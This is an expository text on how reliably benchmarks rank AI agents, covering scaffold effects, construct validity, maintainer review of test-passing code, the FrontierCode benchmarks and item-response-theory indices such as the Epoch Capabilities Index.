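Across all nine benchmarks, reliability is between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models alone. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, and that largest gain would be on τ-bench airline. Model rankings would hardly improve on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites.

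The low figures come partly from a shortage of scaffolds. Each benchmark has only two or three, usually a general one and one or more built for that benchmark. Comparing general scaffolds with specialized ones may exaggerate how much the choice matters to someone deciding between two general ones. Having so few scaffolds also makes the estimates very uncertain. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds on the ranking of models is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Similar models are also harder to rank than very different ones, so the same benchmark could rank a more varied group well.

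Changing an agent's scaffold can change which tasks it completes without changing its average score much. Hardy and colleagues found an 84% probability that task-by-task differences between scaffolds are larger than those between models. If a company replaces its scaffold and the average score stays the same, the agent might still fail some jobs it used to complete.

The experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues gives more direct evidence because it tested every combination of five factors, so each could be varied with the others held fixed: what the agent was told about the scientific model, its reasoning, its instructions to check its work, its time limit and the language model itself. Going from no information to a full recipe mattered more than quadrupling the time limit or using a language model with eleven times as many parameters. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information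 or a capable enough model to use it. Asking the agent to verify its answer barely changed how it checked its work, but giving it a verification tool changed this substantially. The experiment used only four tasks and three language models, all from the Qwen3.5 family, so other models might differ by more.

Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks makes a general ranking of models more reliable. A model can suit one benchmark unusually well, and the error this causes shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows. Hardy and colleagues estimate that with the same total number of tasks, reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000, while running 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

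The result applies to rankings, not absolute scores. If an airline requires a success rate of 80%, harder tasks can put every agent below that threshold without changing their order. The formula for the reliability of absolute scores therefore has to include task difficulty and the general effect of scaffolds. By this measure, reliability was lower for all nine benchmarks and close to zero for several. A rule that allows agents into service if they score above a fixed threshold would need much better evidence than a ranking does.

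### Construct validity

A test can rank agents the same way every time and still have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an extreme case in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct outcome was to leave the bookings alone. An agent that does nothing would get the same score on every run, but that score doesn't measure its ability to do customer service.

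Caban describes several validity checks from psychological testing. For an airline test, an evaluator can check whether the tasks cover the full range of customer requests (content validity) and whether agents with higher scores also do better with real customers (criterion validity). The evaluator can also check whether scores agree more with other customer service tests than with tests of unrelated skills.

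One study that Caban cites compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench retail tasks. Agents' success rates changed by up to nine points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations also understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Caban suggests multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading to get an upper limit on the validity of the whole test. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it is a useful warning that errors add up, but nobody has measured the validity of the grading for the benchmarks Caban examined.

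### Passing tests and producing usable work

Automatic tests check whether a program does certain things, but its maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will cause trouble later. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its proposed changes, including four that had passed the tests, and found none that a maintainer could accept without further work.

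All four changes that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each change, about a third of the time the original programmers took for the whole task. The agent had therefore done useful work that would score zero under a strict "ready to use" standard. The sample is tiny, and these projects have higher standards than much commercial software.

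METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time accepted only 68% of them.

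METR used that 68% to correct for the maintainers' strictness:

adjusted score = share of AI changes accepted / 0.68.

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic grader's scores were still 24 points higher on average than the maintainers'. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

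Some of the rejections were about style, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different today.

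Human review is slow, and reviewers disagree. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to make maintainers' judgement repeatable. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover correctness, the quality of the agent's own tests, style and whether the change stays within the scope of the task. A solution scores zero if it fails an essential criterion, and otherwise gets the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

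Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is a harder version of the benchmark. It adds projects and kinds of work, such as security fixes, and sets stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1.

| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
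| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models score within eight points of each other on the old version and are spread over 22 points on the new one. Cognition's model, SWE-2, falls from third place to last, so the company doesn't seem to have designed the new version to favor its own model. The tasks, their size and the standards all changed at once, so the scores don't show which change widened the gaps between models.

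These criteria capture much more of what a maintainer wants than tests alone do, but a live reviewer can still object to something the criteria's author didn't foresee. Automatic tests are still useful for checking specific behaviour, because they take little effort to run and give the same result every time. For criteria that need judgement, a benchmark's makers should also publish how often independent graders agree. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

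### The case for one number

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to combine results from many benchmarks. Models that do well on one tend to do well on others, and an average over many tests has less chance error than any single test. Hardy and colleagues compared how the nine benchmarks ranked models and found a positive rank correlation in 32 of the 36 pairs. Most of the correlations were weak. The median was about 0.2, which means that a typical pair of benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 60% of the time. Noise in each benchmark lowers these figures, and they would be higher for models that differed more in ability.

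A simple average treats a model unfairly if evaluators tested it only on hard benchmarks. Item-response theory, another method from educational testing, corrects for this. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite index from Epoch AI, uses it to put models on one scale even when they haven't taken the same tests. In a common form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

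where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. When θ equals b, the expected score is 50%. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Models that have taken several benchmarks link the difficulties together, much as students who sit two exams make it possible to compare the exams.

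Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 140, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model that scores 73% on the easier one has an estimated ability of about 135. The formula then predicts a score on the harder one of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (135 − 140))) ≈ 27%,

although nobody has run the model on it. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so the index's makers have to fix them. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130, the original GPT-4 at 126.2 and the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.7. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so small differences in the index mean little.

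Hardy and colleagues estimated model ability with a closely related method and tested how well the estimates predict results elsewhere. They compared the estimated order of models with the order on four outside benchmarks, first removing the matching data where an outside benchmark overlapped with their own. The rank correlation averaged 0.79, against 0.46 for a simple average of scores, which means the estimates put about 89% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 73% for the simple average. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the advantage over the simple average was not statistically clear on any single benchmark. Still, a buyer who knows nothing else about two models would do well to start with the one with the higher estimate.

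### Why a shared ability doesn't bound failure on a task

An index that gives each model a single ability score predicts that a stronger model will do better on every benchmark, but real results don't always fit. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists SWE-2 first among seven models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 92.8% against 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. The three-point lead on the older test could easily be luck, and scores this close to 100% may hide real differences in ability. Still, a prediction of SWE-2's Terminal-Bench 4 result based on the older test would have been badly wrong.

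The differences are larger on single tasks. Hardy and colleagues measured variation in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. The standard deviation of models' general ability was 0.78. A model's particular strength or weakness on a single task had a standard deviation of 0.88, and a scaffold's had 1.03. If the two are independent, together they have a standard deviation of

√(0.88² + 1.03²) ≈ 1.35,

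well above the 0.78 for general ability.

Suppose an agent's general ability and a task's difficulty imply an 80% chance of success, or log-odds of 1.39. If these strengths and weaknesses follow a bell curve, the agent's real chance would be about 51% or lower on one such task in six, and 21% or lower on one in 44. These figures are rough because the study had few scaffolds and few repeated runs. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it doesn't allow for an agent that can never complete a refund because it lacks the tool to do so.

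Scores on whole benchmarks can still follow general ability closely, because an agent's strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks largely cancel out in an average. A standard deviation of 1.35 on single tasks shrinks to about 0.14 in the average of 100 tasks. The correlation between benchmarks is therefore evidence about averages and would be almost as strong if every agent had a few tasks it always failed. Adding more benchmarks to the index makes the estimate of general ability more precise but doesn't reveal such failures.

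An airline could sensibly use an index to decide which agents to try first, but it would have to test refunds to find out how often an agent fails at them. If the agent handled 300 randomly chosen refund requests from the airline's own records without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1% by the rule of three, regardless of its rank in the index.
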